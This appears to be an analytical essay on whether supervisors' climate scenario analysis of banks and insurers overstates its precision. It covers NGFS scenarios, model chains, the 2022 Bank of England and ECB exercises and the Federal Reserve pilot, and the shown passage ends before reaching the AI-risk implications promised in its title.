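# Is climate scenario analysis in financial supervision false precision? The arguments, the replies, and what they imply for catastrophic AI risk

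## How supervisors turn a climate future into a financial figure

In banking and insurance, climate scenario analysis means working out how a specified climate and policy future would affect a firm or the financial system. Prudential supervisors ask for much of this analysis. They are the public bodies that check whether banks can repay their depositors and insurers can pay their claims. A large part of their work concerns capital, a firm's own money, which absorbs losses before customers bear any. In the UK, the supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. In the EU, national authorities share the job with the European Central Bank.

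Supervisors divide climate-related financial losses into physical risk and transition risk. Physical risk is loss from the changing climate itself, such as from floods that ruin mortgaged houses, heat that slows building work, or rising seas. Transition risk is loss from the move to a low-carbon economy, through policy, technology or demand, as when a carbon tax bankrupts a cement maker that owes a bank money. Cutting emissions early and sharply brings some transition risk but avoids much of the physical risk. If the cuts are late and uneven, both risks can be high.

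### Forecasts, stress tests and scenarios

A forecast states what its maker expects to happen. A stress test calculates losses under a severe but plausible shock, such as a deep recession, and supervisors often use it to check whether a firm holds enough capital. Scenario analysis explores what would happen under a given set of conditions, which the people running it need not expect to occur. *Climate scenario analysis* (2024), published by the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, contrasts this approach with traditional risk models, which rely on historical data, a poor guide to climate conditions that banks have not yet faced.

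In practice the labels overlap. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand called its 2023 exercise a climate stress test, although its scenarios ran to 2050 and ordinary stress tests cover at most three to five years.

### The NGFS and its scenarios

Most supervisors begin with the scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that has published them free of charge since 2020. The NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) describes two sets. The long-term set runs to 2100. Its current version, Phase V, dates from November 2024 and has seven scenarios in four families.

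| Scenario | Family | What happens | Median warming by end of century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Demand | Orderly | People use less energy, which makes net zero around 2050 cheaper | 1.1°C |
| Net Zero 2050 | Orderly | Governments act at once and tighten policy steadily | 1.4°C |
| Below 2°C | Orderly | Governments tighten policy more gradually | 1.8°C |
| Delayed Transition | Disorderly | Nothing new until 2030, then abrupt action | 1.7°C |
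| Nationally Determined Contributions | Hot house world | Countries carry out all their pledges under the Paris Agreement | 2.3°C |
| Fragmented World | Too little, too late | Countries act late and out of step | 2.4°C |
| Current Policies | Hot house world | Governments add nothing to existing policy | 3.0°C |

The NGFS states that its scenarios are not forecasts and that it does not rank them by probability. They trace smooth structural change over decades, without the sudden shocks that usually cause banks to fail.

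The NGFS published four short-term scenarios in May 2025 to fill that gap, all running only to 2030. In "Sudden Wake-Up Call", public opinion and policy turn in 2027, carbon prices jump and investors dump the assets of polluting industries. In "Disasters and Policy Stagnation", droughts and floods strike one region after another in 2026 and 2027. The other two are "Highway to Paris", a gradual and coordinated transition, and "Diverging Realities", in which rich countries decarbonise while disasters elsewhere cut off their supplies of critical raw materials.

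### From emissions to a loss

Supervisors use a chain of six or seven models, run by different people, to estimate what a climate scenario such as Net Zero 2050 or Current Policies would cost a bank.

The process begins with an emissions path. Research institutes working with the NGFS produce it with integrated assessment models, which simulate the energy system, land use and the economy together. The modellers set a climate goal or a set of policies, assume a middle-of-the-road course for population and economic growth, and enter costs for each technology. The model then finds the mix of energy and land use that meets the goal at the lowest cost or the highest welfare. The results include yearly emissions and a "shadow" carbon price, which is the cost of the last tonne of cuts needed to reach the goal. This price measures how strict policy has to be, and it can differ greatly from any price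 that companies pay. For net zero by 2050, NGFS (2024) put it at around $300 per tonne of CO2 by 2035. The institutes run three such models (GCAM, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and REMIND-MAgPIE) because the models differ in basic ways, such as how much of the future their simulated decision-makers can foresee.

The emissions then go into MAGICC, a simplified climate model that approximates the much larger models climate scientists use. It produces a range of temperatures for each scenario. The figures in the table above are medians, so half of the model's results for each scenario are warmer.

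Next comes the damage function, a formula that turns a change in climate, usually warming, into a loss of economic output. If Y₀ is what a country would produce in a world without climate change, and D is the share lost at a given level of warming, then output is

Y = Y₀ × (1 − D).

Economists estimate D mostly from records of how output has responded to past weather. A loss of 10% in 2050 therefore means that the economy is 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been that year, not that it is smaller than it is today. The world economy keeps growing in all the NGFS scenarios.

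The estimated losses depend heavily on the choice of formula. Up to Phase IV, the previous version, the NGFS used a damage function based only on average temperature. In Phase V it switched to one that also counts temperature swings, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain, and that allows a bad year to reduce growth for up to ten years afterwards. The estimated loss of global GDP in 2050 rose from 2% to 7% under Net Zero 2050 and from 5% to 15% under Current Policies. Most of the increase came from the effect on growth in later years. The study behind the new function has since been retracted. Neither version includes tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly.

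The NGFS estimates the damage from individual disasters separately. Heatwaves lower labour productivity, droughts cut crop yields, and cyclones and river floods destroy property. Since the Phase V function already captures some extreme weather, the NGFS warns users against simply adding the two sets of losses.

NiGEM, a macroeconomic model of the sort that central banks use for ordinary forecasting, then converts carbon prices, energy use and climate damage into national figures for output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. In the long-term scenarios, NiGEM's results do not feed back into the earlier models, so a slump in NiGEM does not change investment in power stations. The short-term scenarios use a different chain of models. GEM-E3 calculates production by sector, EIRIN adds inflation and the response of central banks, and CLIMACRED estimates default risk and the cost of borrowing.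 The modellers then feed CLIMACRED's estimates back into GEM-E3 for a final run.

### From national output to a firm's books

National GDP is too coarse for a lender whose borrowers are steelworks and software houses, so somebody has to divide the loss among industries. The short-term scenarios come with figures for more than 50 sectors. For the long-term ones, supervisors or firms usually do the dividing themselves. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, devised a simple method for a stress test in 2018. It gave each sector a "transition vulnerability factor", based on the emissions embodied in its products, including those of its suppliers, relative to the value it adds. The factors average 1 across the economy. The National Bank of Slovakia later used them to scale the fall in companies' revenue:

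fall in sector revenue = vulnerability factor × fall in GDP.

Under this rule, a 3% fall in GDP becomes a 12% fall in revenue for a sector with a factor of 4. The 12% comes from the assumption that losses spread in proportion to emissions, not from observation. De Nederlandsche Bank adjusted the factors in some of its scenarios because emissions alone do not always capture the risk.

For a bank, lower revenue or higher costs raise a borrower's probability of default, the chance that it fails to repay within a stated period. The standard formula for the expected loss on a loan is

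expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed.

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to chemical companies and would lose 40% of any loan that defaults. If the scenario raises the yearly probability of default from 1% to 2%, the expected loss rises from €400,000 to €800,000 a year. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the rise from 1% to 2%, which in turn depends on every assumption made from the emissions path onward.

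Insurers estimate both their future claims and the value of their investments. For claims, they use natural catastrophe models, which simulate storms and floods at the level of towns or single properties. Japan's Financial Services Agency gave its insurers a common model of typhoons and floods for an exercise on claims in 2050 and 2100, and participation rose from 3 insurance groups to 19 insurers because small firms no longer had to build their own. For investments, insurers revalue their shares and bonds. The Bank of England has done the same for the government bonds it holds. It extended the NGFS interest rates to bonds of every maturity, estimated how each country's debt and credit rating would change, and repriced the portfolio. The scenario ran to 2050, but the Bank assumed that markets would price in all the scenario's adverse effects in the first year.

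The reported loss is the total of such results, in money or as a fall in the firm's capital ratio, measured against a baseline. It also depends on whether the firm may react. A "static" balance sheet keeps the same loans and investments throughout, while a "dynamic" one lets the firm sell, reprice or withdraw. The International Monetary Fund tried both for Japan, and letting loan books grow and shrink with their industries lowered the banks' capital ratio by a further 0.1 percentage points under Net Zero 2050. Firms can also interpret "static" differently. When the French supervisor asked insurers to hold their portfolios fixed, some kept the same mix by market value and others by accounting value, and their results diverged.

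Supervisors also alter scenarios that look too mild. In Japan's first pilot, projected credit losses were modest, partly because companies could pass carbon costs on to customers quickly and almost in full. For the second pilot, in 2025, the Bank of Japan and the Financial Services Agency cut the assumed pass-through by 30% in the first year and by less in the next three, and gave companies three years to adjust to higher carbon prices. According to the NGFS, these changes made the scenario more realistic.

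### Who has to do it

In some exercises, the supervisor sets one scenario for all firms so that results can be compared. It then either does the calculation itself from data that firms report ("top-down") or has the firms do it ("bottom-up"). In other exercises, each firm picks scenarios to suit its own business and the supervisor reviews the work. The main legal duty in the EU and the current expectations in the UK concern exercises that firms design.

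EU insurers will do their climate scenario analysis in the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), an insurer's regular report on its risks and the capital it needs to cover them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) added this requirement as Article 45a of Solvency II, the EU's law on insurance supervision. Every insurer must assess whether climate change exposes it to material risk. If it does, the insurer must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming "significantly higher" than that, and analyse at least every three years how each would affect its business. Small and non-complex insurers need only make the initial assessment. Member states must apply the rules from 30 January 2027.

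The article prescribes no model or damage function. The recital that explains it justifies using the ORSA on the grounds that some risks are difficult to quantify or emerge over a longer period than the one used for the standard capital requirement. So EU legislators put climate scenarios in the ORSA partly because they doubted that a formula could capture the risk.

The duty is less new than its date suggests. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, had called for at least two long-term scenarios in an earlier Opinion, according to its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise* (2025), which reviews how insurers use such scenarios. More detailed EU rules on managing sustainability risks were still unsettled at the end of 2025, according to The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025).

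UK supervision covers banks as well as insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Supervisory statement 5/25* (2025) took effect on 3 December 2025, replacing a 2019 statement, and gave firms until 3 June 2026 to review where they fell short. It sets no minimum number of scenarios. A small or lightly exposed firm can examine one plausible future and test how much the result changes with the assumptions. Larger or more exposed firms should run several exercises and fit the scenario to the purpose, using a likely future over the medium to long term for business strategy and a severe but plausible one for capital. Banks report on capital in their internal assessment, the ICAAP, and insurers in theirs, the ORSA. Firms must hold capital against material climate risks that they have not otherwise reduced, so a scenario can cost a UK firm money.

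For remote risks, the PRA prefers narrative scenarios to the full chain of models. These scenarios are described mainly in words, and experts judge the rough size of the loss. The PRA also asks materially exposed firms to consider a reverse stress test, which starts from the firm's failure and works backward to what could cause it. American bank regulators, by contrast, withdrew their climate guidance in 2025.

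Critics raise three objections to climate scenario analysis. They say its figures have false precision, meaning they are stated more exactly than the evidence allows. They say it is a ritual that firms perform for the supervisor's files without changing a loan, a premium or an investment. And they say it takes supervisors outside their mandate, the tasks and powers the law gives them.

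## Why supervisors ask for climate scenarios despite the uncertainty

Supervisors share much of their critics' doubt about the figures. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes scenario analysis as "still in its infancy" and the uncertainty around the projected losses as very large. The *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) from the European Central Bank (ECB) covers a similar exercise and also says the results should be interpreted with caution.

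The case for using climate scenarios despite the uncertainty rests on four claims. Past data cannot describe a changing climate. Scenarios are not forecasts, so nobody has to believe they will come true. Firms gain data and skill from the exercise even when its estimates are poor. And a bank that leaves climate out of its calculations in effect estimates its climate losses at zero.

### Past losses are a poor guide

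A bank normally estimates a borrower's probability of default from what happened to similar borrowers, which works as long as the future resembles the past. In one Bank of England scenario, the carbon price rises from $30 a tonne in 2030 to more than $1,000 in 2050, and no lender has records of how steelmakers fare at such a price. The NGFS warns that past weather losses understate future ones because the pattern of extreme events is shifting, and that the economic effects of warming beyond about 2°C become very difficult to assess.

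The ECB saw signs of the problem in the banks' own projections of credit risk, which in many cases responded little to the shocks in the scenarios. It explained that many banks had only begun to build climate into their credit models. A model fitted to decades of low carbon prices gives a bank little basis for estimating the effect of high ones.

All this makes a good case for some forward-looking method, but a weaker one for the particular chain of models that supervisors use, because those models still rely on past data, in the damage function among other places. When the Bank of England revalued its government bonds under climate scenarios, it used historical data to estimate how investors respond to a country's debt and credit rating. The NGFS seems aware of this limit. For high levels of warming, it advises central banks to look beyond these models to methods for making decisions when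 nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.

### The two exercises of 2022

The Bank of England launched its exercise in June 2021 and published the results in May 2022. It covered seven banks and building societies, five life insurers and a group of general insurers that included ten syndicates at Lloyd's of London. The banks accounted for around 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses. The firms did the calculations themselves for three 30-year scenarios, using their balance sheets from the end of 2020.

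In "Early Action", governments tighten policy gradually from the start. In "Late Action", they wait a decade and then move suddenly, which puts the UK into a short recession with unemployment at 8.5%. In "No Additional Action", they do nothing more, and warming reaches 3.3°C by the end of the 30 years. Nobody expects that much warming so soon, but the Bank moved conditions from later in the century forward to fit them within the exercise.

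Late Action more than doubled the banks' loss rates and added about £110 billion to their losses over the period. Their climate-related losses were 30% higher than under Early Action. No Additional Action raised the banks' loss rates by just over half, but it was the worst of the three for insurers. Life insurers' investments lost just over 15% of their market value, and UK general insurers projected that their average yearly losses would rise by around 50% by the end of the period. Across firms and scenarios, the average cost was equivalent to 10–15% of annual profits. The Bank of England concluded that banks and insurers could bear the costs of a transition to net zero without a substantial effect on their capital.

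The Bank warned that these figures could be too high or too low. Assuming fixed balance sheets probably raised the estimated losses, since over 30 years a bank would stop lending to failing industries. But the estimates were lowered by leaving out banks' trading losses and the migration and conflict that severe warming could bring. The Bank's staff calculated that the increase in UK insurance losses could be up to four times what the insurers had submitted. The Bank also ruled out using the exercise to set capital requirements.

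The ECB published its results in July 2022. According to S&P Global (2022), 104 banks took part and 41 of them projected losses. All 104 answered a questionnaire about their methods and reported their income from high-emitting industries and the emissions of their largest borrowers in those industries. The ECB specified the scenarios for the projections: three transition paths over 30 years, an abrupt rise in carbon prices over three years, a severe flood, and a drought with a heatwave.

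The carbon price shock, the flood and the drought would together cost the 41 banks about €70 billion. The ECB said this figure "significantly understates the actual risk" and gave four reasons. The scenarios did not include a recession alongside the climate shocks, the banks' data and models captured climate only crudely, supervisors had not added their own corrections as they might in an ordinary test, and the exercise covered only about a third of the banks' exposures.

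The scenario was mild by the standards of stress testing. Even with the sudden carbon price, the EU economy grew by about 7.4% over three years, against 10.5% in the baseline. The ordinary 2021 stress test produced almost €400 billion of losses across 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the climate test left so much out, but a reader could easily conclude from them that climate was a minor risk.

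The ECB had even less confidence in the 30-year projections, which it offered only as a qualitative guide to direction. None of the results had direct capital consequences, and they informed the ECB's yearly review of each bank only indirectly and qualitatively. The Federal Reserve's later pilot had no capital consequences either.

### Can a "what if" guide capital or lending?

The ECB set its scenario of a drought and heatwave in Europe on 1 January because banks' year-end data gave a convenient starting point. A heatwave on that date was clearly not meant as a forecast. The "what if" defence is appealing because it lets a supervisor examine a risk without claiming to know when or whether it will happen.

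In *Purposeful scenario analysis*, a London School of Economics policy paper, Täger and Dikau (2023) defend not assigning probabilities to scenarios. They argue that probabilities can hide the uncertainty the exercise should reveal, so plausibility has to replace likelihood. The NGFS takes the same position on its own scenarios.

But calling a result "not a forecast" defends only part of it. Each result has the form "if these conditions hold, this bank loses that much". Supervisors needn't believe the conditions will hold, but the estimated loss is still a claim about what would happen if they did, and it can be wrong. In the Bank of England's exercise, all the banks worked from the same scenarios. Yet when they estimated loss rates on the same corporate customers, the most conservative estimates were on average around ten times the least conservative. Different views of where climate policy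 is heading can explain only part of that spread, because most of the policy path was already specified in the scenarios.

Ordinary stress tests show that a conditional figure can still guide capital requirements. Supervisors use them to check that a bank would survive a specified recession, even if they don't expect that recession to happen. But they can compare it with real recessions to judge whether it is severe but plausible, and banks have records of how their borrowers fared in those. "Severe but plausible" is a rough judgement of likelihood, since no supervisor makes banks hold capital against every imaginable disaster. Anyone who uses a climate scenario to set capital requirements has to make the same judgement with much less evidence.

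Lending decisions depend more directly on probabilities. Suppose a loan to a refinery would cost a bank €1 million if governments tightened climate policy gradually and €5 million if they did it abruptly. A bank that gives the abrupt case a 10% chance should expect to lose €1.4 million. At 50%, the expected loss is €3 million, and an interest rate set to cover €1.4 million would be too low. The bank can take the loss in each case from the scenarios, but it has to get the probabilities from somewhere else.

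A bank can use the results without guessing which scenario will happen. It can turn down a loan that does badly in every scenario, or limit how much it lends to one industry. Comparisons between scenarios need more care. The Bank of England and the ECB both reported that an early, orderly transition would cost banks less than a late one. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both took their scenarios from the NGFS, and delay is expensive in those scenarios partly by design. The Bank of England's Late Action scenario, for instance, included a recession.

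The label also doesn't determine how firms use a scenario. Täger and Dikau warn that firms may treat a scenario with a reputation as "most likely" or "middle-of-the-road" as a quasi-forecast. If enough firms do so, they will all overlook whatever the scenario leaves out, and their combined decisions may even help make it happen. Several supervisors had used the NGFS scenarios for stress testing, but Täger and Dikau consider them unfit for that purpose because they probably underestimate climate risk, as the NGFS itself and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had acknowledged.

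### What firms learn from the work

Supervisors said from the outset that they wanted firms to learn from these exercises. The ECB called its climate stress test a "joint learning exercise", and the NGFS lists capacity building as a purpose in its own right. On this view, the projected loss is a by-product. A bank that has to estimate flood losses must first find out where its borrowers' factories are, and that information stays useful even if the bank later discards the estimate.

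*Learning from the 2021/22 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES) Exercise*, by Ranger, Bloomfield and colleagues, drew on feedback from firms that took part in the Bank of England's exercise, including workshops in January 2023. Its central finding was that the exercise had raised the firms' skill and awareness and brought climate further into their risk management. The firms said the value lay in the process and the conversations it started, and that nobody should read too much into the absolute numbers. Most thought the overall range of transition losses looked about right. They found it much harder to tell one borrower from another, which lenders need to do. Ranger and colleagues judged the physical risk figures to be close to a lower bound.

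These are participants' accounts of their own improvement, so they deserve some discount, and whether the new skills changed any lending is a separate question. It is also unclear who acquired the skills. Many firms relied on outside consultants and model vendors, often the same few, and complained that they could not see inside the vendors' models or adapt them. Täger and Dikau had the same worry. Firms should in principle build more expertise by doing the calculations themselves than by having the supervisor do them, but they may not if they buy the results from outsiders.

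Some useful findings from the ECB's climate stress test did not need a scenario, so they do not depend on its €70 billion loss estimate. The 22 highest-emitting industries supplied more than 60% of the interest the banks earned from non-financial companies. Banks reported different emissions for the same borrower because they had filled gaps in the data with different estimates. Around 60% of the banks had no well-integrated framework for climate stress testing.

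The Bank of England's exercise showed how firms' reactions to climate change could affect one another, which a data request could not have done. The Bank asked firms how they would respond to each scenario and combined their answers. Banks and insurers planned to withdraw from much the same carbon-intensive sectors, which could leave energy companies short of finance before renewable supply had grown enough to replace them. Insurers' answers implied that, with no further climate action, about 7% of the UK households they covered could end up without insurance. Homes that nobody will insure are hard to mortgage, so the insurers' reaction would also affect banks. The 7% estimate may be far too high or too low, but the connection between the two industries is real, and no single firm would have seen all of it from its own books.

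The learning defence also weakens with repetition. It can excuse poor figures in a first attempt, when neither supervisors nor firms have done the work before. Ranger and colleagues recommend that supervisors repeat such exercises, but at a frequency that reflects the high cost to firms. By the third or fourth round, a firm could reasonably ask for figures it can use.

### Leaving climate out is also a choice

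The remaining argument is that a bank that ignores climate change in effect sets the damage function to zero, which nobody defends as an estimate. The bank has to decide today what interest to charge on a 25-year mortgage near a river. If its model has no term for climate, it will charge the rate that would be right if climate change cost nothing. The NGFS comes closest to making this argument when it discusses baselines. The economic model behind its long-term scenarios starts from a world with no climate change and no climate policy, which is roughly the world a lender assumes when it ignores climate. The NGFS describes that world as hypothetical and not as a plausible future.

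This argument is a strong reply to the demand that supervisors wait for better data, because firms go on lending and insuring in the meantime, and those decisions still imply a judgement about climate risk. But it does not show that any estimate is better than zero. If the true loss is 4% of output, an estimate of 10% is further from the truth than zero is. The argument also applies to every other risk that a bank's model omits, including wars and pandemics, so a supervisor needs another reason to begin with climate.

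Financial firms do not always treat climate risk as zero. General insurers mostly sell cover for one year at a time and can raise premiums as claims rise, so their prices already reflect some of the warming to date. Banks hold capital that absorbs losses whatever the cause. They lack a specific addition for climate, and their existing capital may or may not be large enough without one.

The supervisors' own totals also count some losses as zero. The ECB's €70 billion leaves out the two-thirds of exposures outside the test and any losses from a recession, and the Bank of England's £110 billion leaves out trading losses. Both supervisors disclosed these gaps, but people quote the headline figures without them. A partial total can therefore give the impression that the risk has been measured, which omitting climate altogether does not.

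### From exploration to capital

In 2022, a supervisor could answer most complaints about the figures by saying that few decisions depended on them. In 2023, Täger and Dikau cited a count of 67 exercises completed, under way or planned in 36 jurisdictions, but said these had not yet led to direct and significant changes in supervisory requirements. They blamed this partly on crude models and more fundamentally on confusion about the purpose of the exercises.

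The NGFS answered some of this in its November 2025 guide. It advises supervisors to decide first whether they want to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, test resilience, develop strategy or build capacity. It also tells users to allow for tail risks (unlikely but very large losses) that its scenarios may miss. Users can make a disaster more severe or a carbon price rise more abrupt, though changing one variable alone may make the scenario inconsistent. European authorities filled the largest gap in the ECB's 2022 test with a later exercise on the EU's "Fit for 55" climate laws. They combined a sudden flight of investors from polluting companies with the economic downturn from an ordinary stress test.

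The advice on communication is that supervisors should publish their methods, main assumptions and limitations, and state the baseline against which they measure losses. Readers need the baseline to interpret a loss figure, because a loss measured against current policies shows what a change of policy would add, whereas one measured against a world without climate change shows the whole burden.

Other changes tie scenario results more closely to capital requirements. The NGFS now has short-term scenarios, and it recommends short horizons for assessing the effect on regulatory capital "more precisely". It also suggests using results to design and calibrate policy instruments, including prudential rules meant to reduce the losses estimated in a scenario exercise. This would rely heavily on scenarios to which the NGFS assigns no probabilities. In 2022 the Bank of England ruled out using its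 own exercise to set capital requirements, but said that the work could help inform future ones. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2025 statement, a scenario can already lead to a UK firm having to hold more capital.

On 21 September 2026 the NGFS published a new guide for supervisors, its first full revision since 2020. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) describes two of the guide's proposals. Supervisors could require a bank to hold extra capital once its lending to high-emitting sectors passes a set threshold. They could also set higher requirements for banks with many mortgages in places that flood repeatedly.

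These are options, and no authority has yet introduced a blanket climate buffer. An NGFS official called the guide a "supervisory roadmap" and not a template for everyone. Mauderer (2026), who chairs the NGFS, stresses that the network does not supervise anyone or set standards, so a buffer would need a decision by a national or European authority.

The design avoids some of the trouble with scenarios, because a supervisor can count a bank's loans to oil companies, or its mortgages on a flood plain, without running a 30-year projection. But somebody still has to choose the threshold and the size of the buffer, and both choices depend on an estimate of how much the bank might lose on those loans. Once a bank has to hold more capital because of that estimate, the supervisor has to defend the estimate as a measure of risk, not just as a learning exercise.

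Some banks are already making such estimates. ESG Post's *ECB updates good practices toolkit* describes banks that have set aside capital buffers for nature-related risks, such as water shortage and pollution, in their internal capital assessments. If banks did the same for climate risk with estimates as far apart as those of 2022, two lenders with the same customers could hold very different amounts of capital against it.

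## The case that the figures are more exact than the knowledge behind them

The charge of false precision concerns how firms and supervisors report a figure as much as how they calculate it. A bank that reports a climate-related loss of €72 million has multiplied together estimates of how much output the economy would lose, how its borrowers would respond, and what share of a defaulted loan it would lose. Any of these estimates could be far off, but the bank usually carries only a single value from each step to the next, so nobody can tell from the €72 million how uncertain they were.

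Information about uncertainty can be lost before a bank starts its calculations. Pitman, Fiedler and colleagues (2022), in *Acute climate risks in the financial system*, object that the input data for the Bank of England's exercise came with none. The Bank warned that its results could be too high or too low, but a reader can't tell from that warning whether a loss of €72 million might really be €60 million or €300 million.

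### How the errors multiply

The following example is invented. A bank has lent €10 billion to companies with a 2% probability of default, and it loses 40% of any loan that defaults. Its expected loss without climate change is €80 million. In the scenario, output falls by 9%, and the bank assumes that the default probability rises by a tenth of its base value for every percentage point of lost output. That takes the default probability from 2% to 3.8% and the expected loss to €152 million, of which climate adds €72 million. In general,

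added loss = amount lent × base default probability × points of output lost × rise per point × share lost in a default.

The bank knows the first two factors fairly well. Suppose it allows a low and a high value for each of the others.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| Rise in default probability per point of output, as a share of its base value | 1/20 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
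| Default probability in the scenario | 2.3% | 3.8% | 8% |
| Share of the loan lost in a default | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected loss without climate | €60m | €80m | €100m |
| Expected loss in the scenario | €69m | €152m | €400m |
| Loss added by climate | €9m | €72m | €300m |

The high result is 33 times the low one, although none of these ranges looks extreme, because the spreads multiply. The high value is 5 times the low one for the fall in output, 4 times for the response of defaults, and 1.67 times for the share lost, and 5 × 4 × 1.67 is about 33.

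The all-low and all-high cases are extremes. If each true value had a one-in-ten chance of being at or below its low estimate, and the errors were independent, all three would be that low only once in a thousand times. A standard approximation for independent errors (the square root of the sum of the squared spreads, on a logarithmic scale) gives a range of roughly €19 million to €175 million. But independence is a generous assumption, because in a deep slump more borrowers default and the property they pledged sells for less, so bad values tend to occur together.

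On these assumptions, €72 million is a reasonable central estimate, but the bank knows only that climate risks would probably add tens of millions of euros to its losses, and possibly a few hundred million.

### Errors that a range can miss

The example deals only with uncertainty about parameters, the numbers inside a formula. A modeller can explore this uncertainty by rerunning the formula with other numbers, which is how MAGICC produces its range of temperatures.

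Uncertainty about the form of the model is harder to explore, because somebody has to build a different model. When the NGFS switched to a damage function based on a study that has since been retracted, its estimated loss for 2050 under Current Policies tripled. A bank that had only varied the numbers in the old function could easily have reported a range that left out the new estimate.

The models also leave things out, such as tipping points, and varying the inputs can't show the effect of what is missing. Accounting for many of the known omissions would raise the estimated losses, so some critics consider the figures too low as well as too exact.

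The scenarios have also changed from one release to the next. Pui, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, compared 254 variables, such as steel output and investment in solar power, across four releases, five scenarios and three integrated assessment models. They measured how far each variable's path moved when they changed only one of the three. Changing the release made more difference than changing the scenario for about 85% of the variables between 2020 and 2025, and still did for nearly half by 2050.

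Even the scenarios' starting points changed between versions. World steel output in 2020 was about 1.7 billion tonnes in Phase II, nearly 2.0 billion in Phase IV, and slightly less than that in Phase V. Yet by 2050, the Phase V path was more than 20% above the Phase IV path.

The five-year comparison is a little unfair, because the scenarios begin with similar policies and have little time to diverge. A revision can also be an improvement, and Pui and colleagues say that some of the differences may come from changed definitions. Carbon prices and total emissions, which the scenario design fixes fairly tightly, stayed comparatively stable. The industry figures, which matter to banks because they lend to steelmakers and builders, were much less stable. A bank that ran Net Zero 2050 on an unchanged loan book in two successive years could report different losses only because the modellers had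 updated their work.

### The Federal Reserve's pilot

In 2023 the US Federal Reserve asked Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to estimate how climate scenarios would change the probability that individual loans default and the share of each loan that would be lost in a default. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) describes the banks' methods in more detail than most supervisors provide.

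One part covered physical risk to home and commercial property loans over one year. Every bank had to model a severe hurricane striking the Northeast in 2023 under the climate of 2050. Each then chose a second disaster and another region based on where it had the most at stake. The banks ran each disaster twice, once for a loss with a 1-in-100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in a year, and once for a loss with a 1-in-200 chance under higher emissions. They then repeated the more severe case assuming nobody had insurance.

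The other part covered transition risk to company loans and commercial property loans from 2023 to 2032. The banks compared two NGFS scenarios, Current Policies and Net Zero 2050. They kept their balance sheets fixed in both parts.

Most of the banks used their existing credit models and changed only the inputs. For a flooded house, they typically subtracted the uninsured damage from the property's value, which raised the loan relative to that value, and then used the model to calculate the new default probability. This assumes that borrowers will behave as similar borrowers did in the past. Some banks acknowledged the problem. They could not check the assumption because they had no historical example of widespread damage without insurance or government help.

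The banks also depended on outside vendors for disaster models, emissions data and missing details about buildings. The vendors kept their models private, so the banks could not fully assess how well the models worked. Methods differed a good deal between banks. Some picked from thousands of simulated hurricanes, while others shifted the paths of historical storms to cross areas where the bank had lent heavily. Some calculated flood and wind damage separately, and others calculated flood damage and added an allowance for wind.

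A bank normally has to validate a model before relying on it, which includes comparing its predictions with what later happened. The Federal Reserve let the banks use models without full validation, provided they did not use them for everyday decisions. The obstacles to a proper review included the lack of any way to test the models against past outcomes, heavy reliance on judgement and "limited reliability of model output". The concession was sensible for an exploratory exercise, since a strict rule would probably have prevented the exercise, but the estimates had passed fewer checks than the figures a bank ordinarily gives its supervisor.

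The table below lists the main estimates. The disaster rows are for the 1-in-200 loss without insurance, and the last two rows compare Net Zero 2050 with Current Policies.

| Test | Loans | Rise in average default probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane in the Northeast | Commercial property | 0.4 |
| Hurricane in the Northeast | Homes | 0.1 |
| Disaster chosen by each bank | Commercial property | 2.6 |
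| Disaster chosen by each bank | Homes | 1.1 |
| Transition | Companies | 0.3 |
| Transition | Commercial property | 1.0 |

These figures are averages over loans, with a small loan counting as much as a large one. The disaster figures leave out one bank whose method did not allow comparison. The averages also don't show how concentrated the damage was. In the disasters the banks chose, the probability of default rose by more than 5 percentage points for about 9% of commercial property loans and 4% of home loans, but changed far less for most loans.

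The estimates varied widely between industries and regions, but this doesn't show that the banks disagreed, since a high carbon price should hurt a power company more than a software company. The results for the disasters the banks chose themselves don't show disagreement either, because those were different events in different places.

Borrowers with loans from more than one of the six banks provide a better test. The banks' estimates of the transition effect were over 1 percentage point apart for more than 20% of the loans to these shared borrowers, and over 5 points apart for almost 6%. On most of these loans the banks were within a point of each other, but even a point is large compared with the average effect on company loans, which was 0.3 points. This comparison is inexact, because the gaps between banks are for the year with the largest effect, while the average covers all ten years.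 Banks also disagree about how borrowers would fare in an ordinary recession, so climate may not explain the whole gap. Still, the estimates for a substantial minority of loans depended heavily on which bank made them, as they had in the Bank of England's exercise.

In the Northeast hurricane scenario, the 1-in-200 storm affected fewer commercial property loans (991) than the milder 1-in-100 storm (1,154), probably because the banks had chosen storms with different paths. The Federal Reserve observed that results for commercial property were especially sensitive to the choice of storm, because there were few properties and each was worth a lot.

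The Federal Reserve did not publish a total loss, and it warned that the banks' estimates were difficult to compare or add up because their methods varied. The charge of false precision therefore largely does not apply to it, although it gave no range around the averages. The banks reported that the uncertainty made it hard to use such estimates for quantitative risk limits, such as a cap on lending in one region.

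### Finer detail than the climate models support

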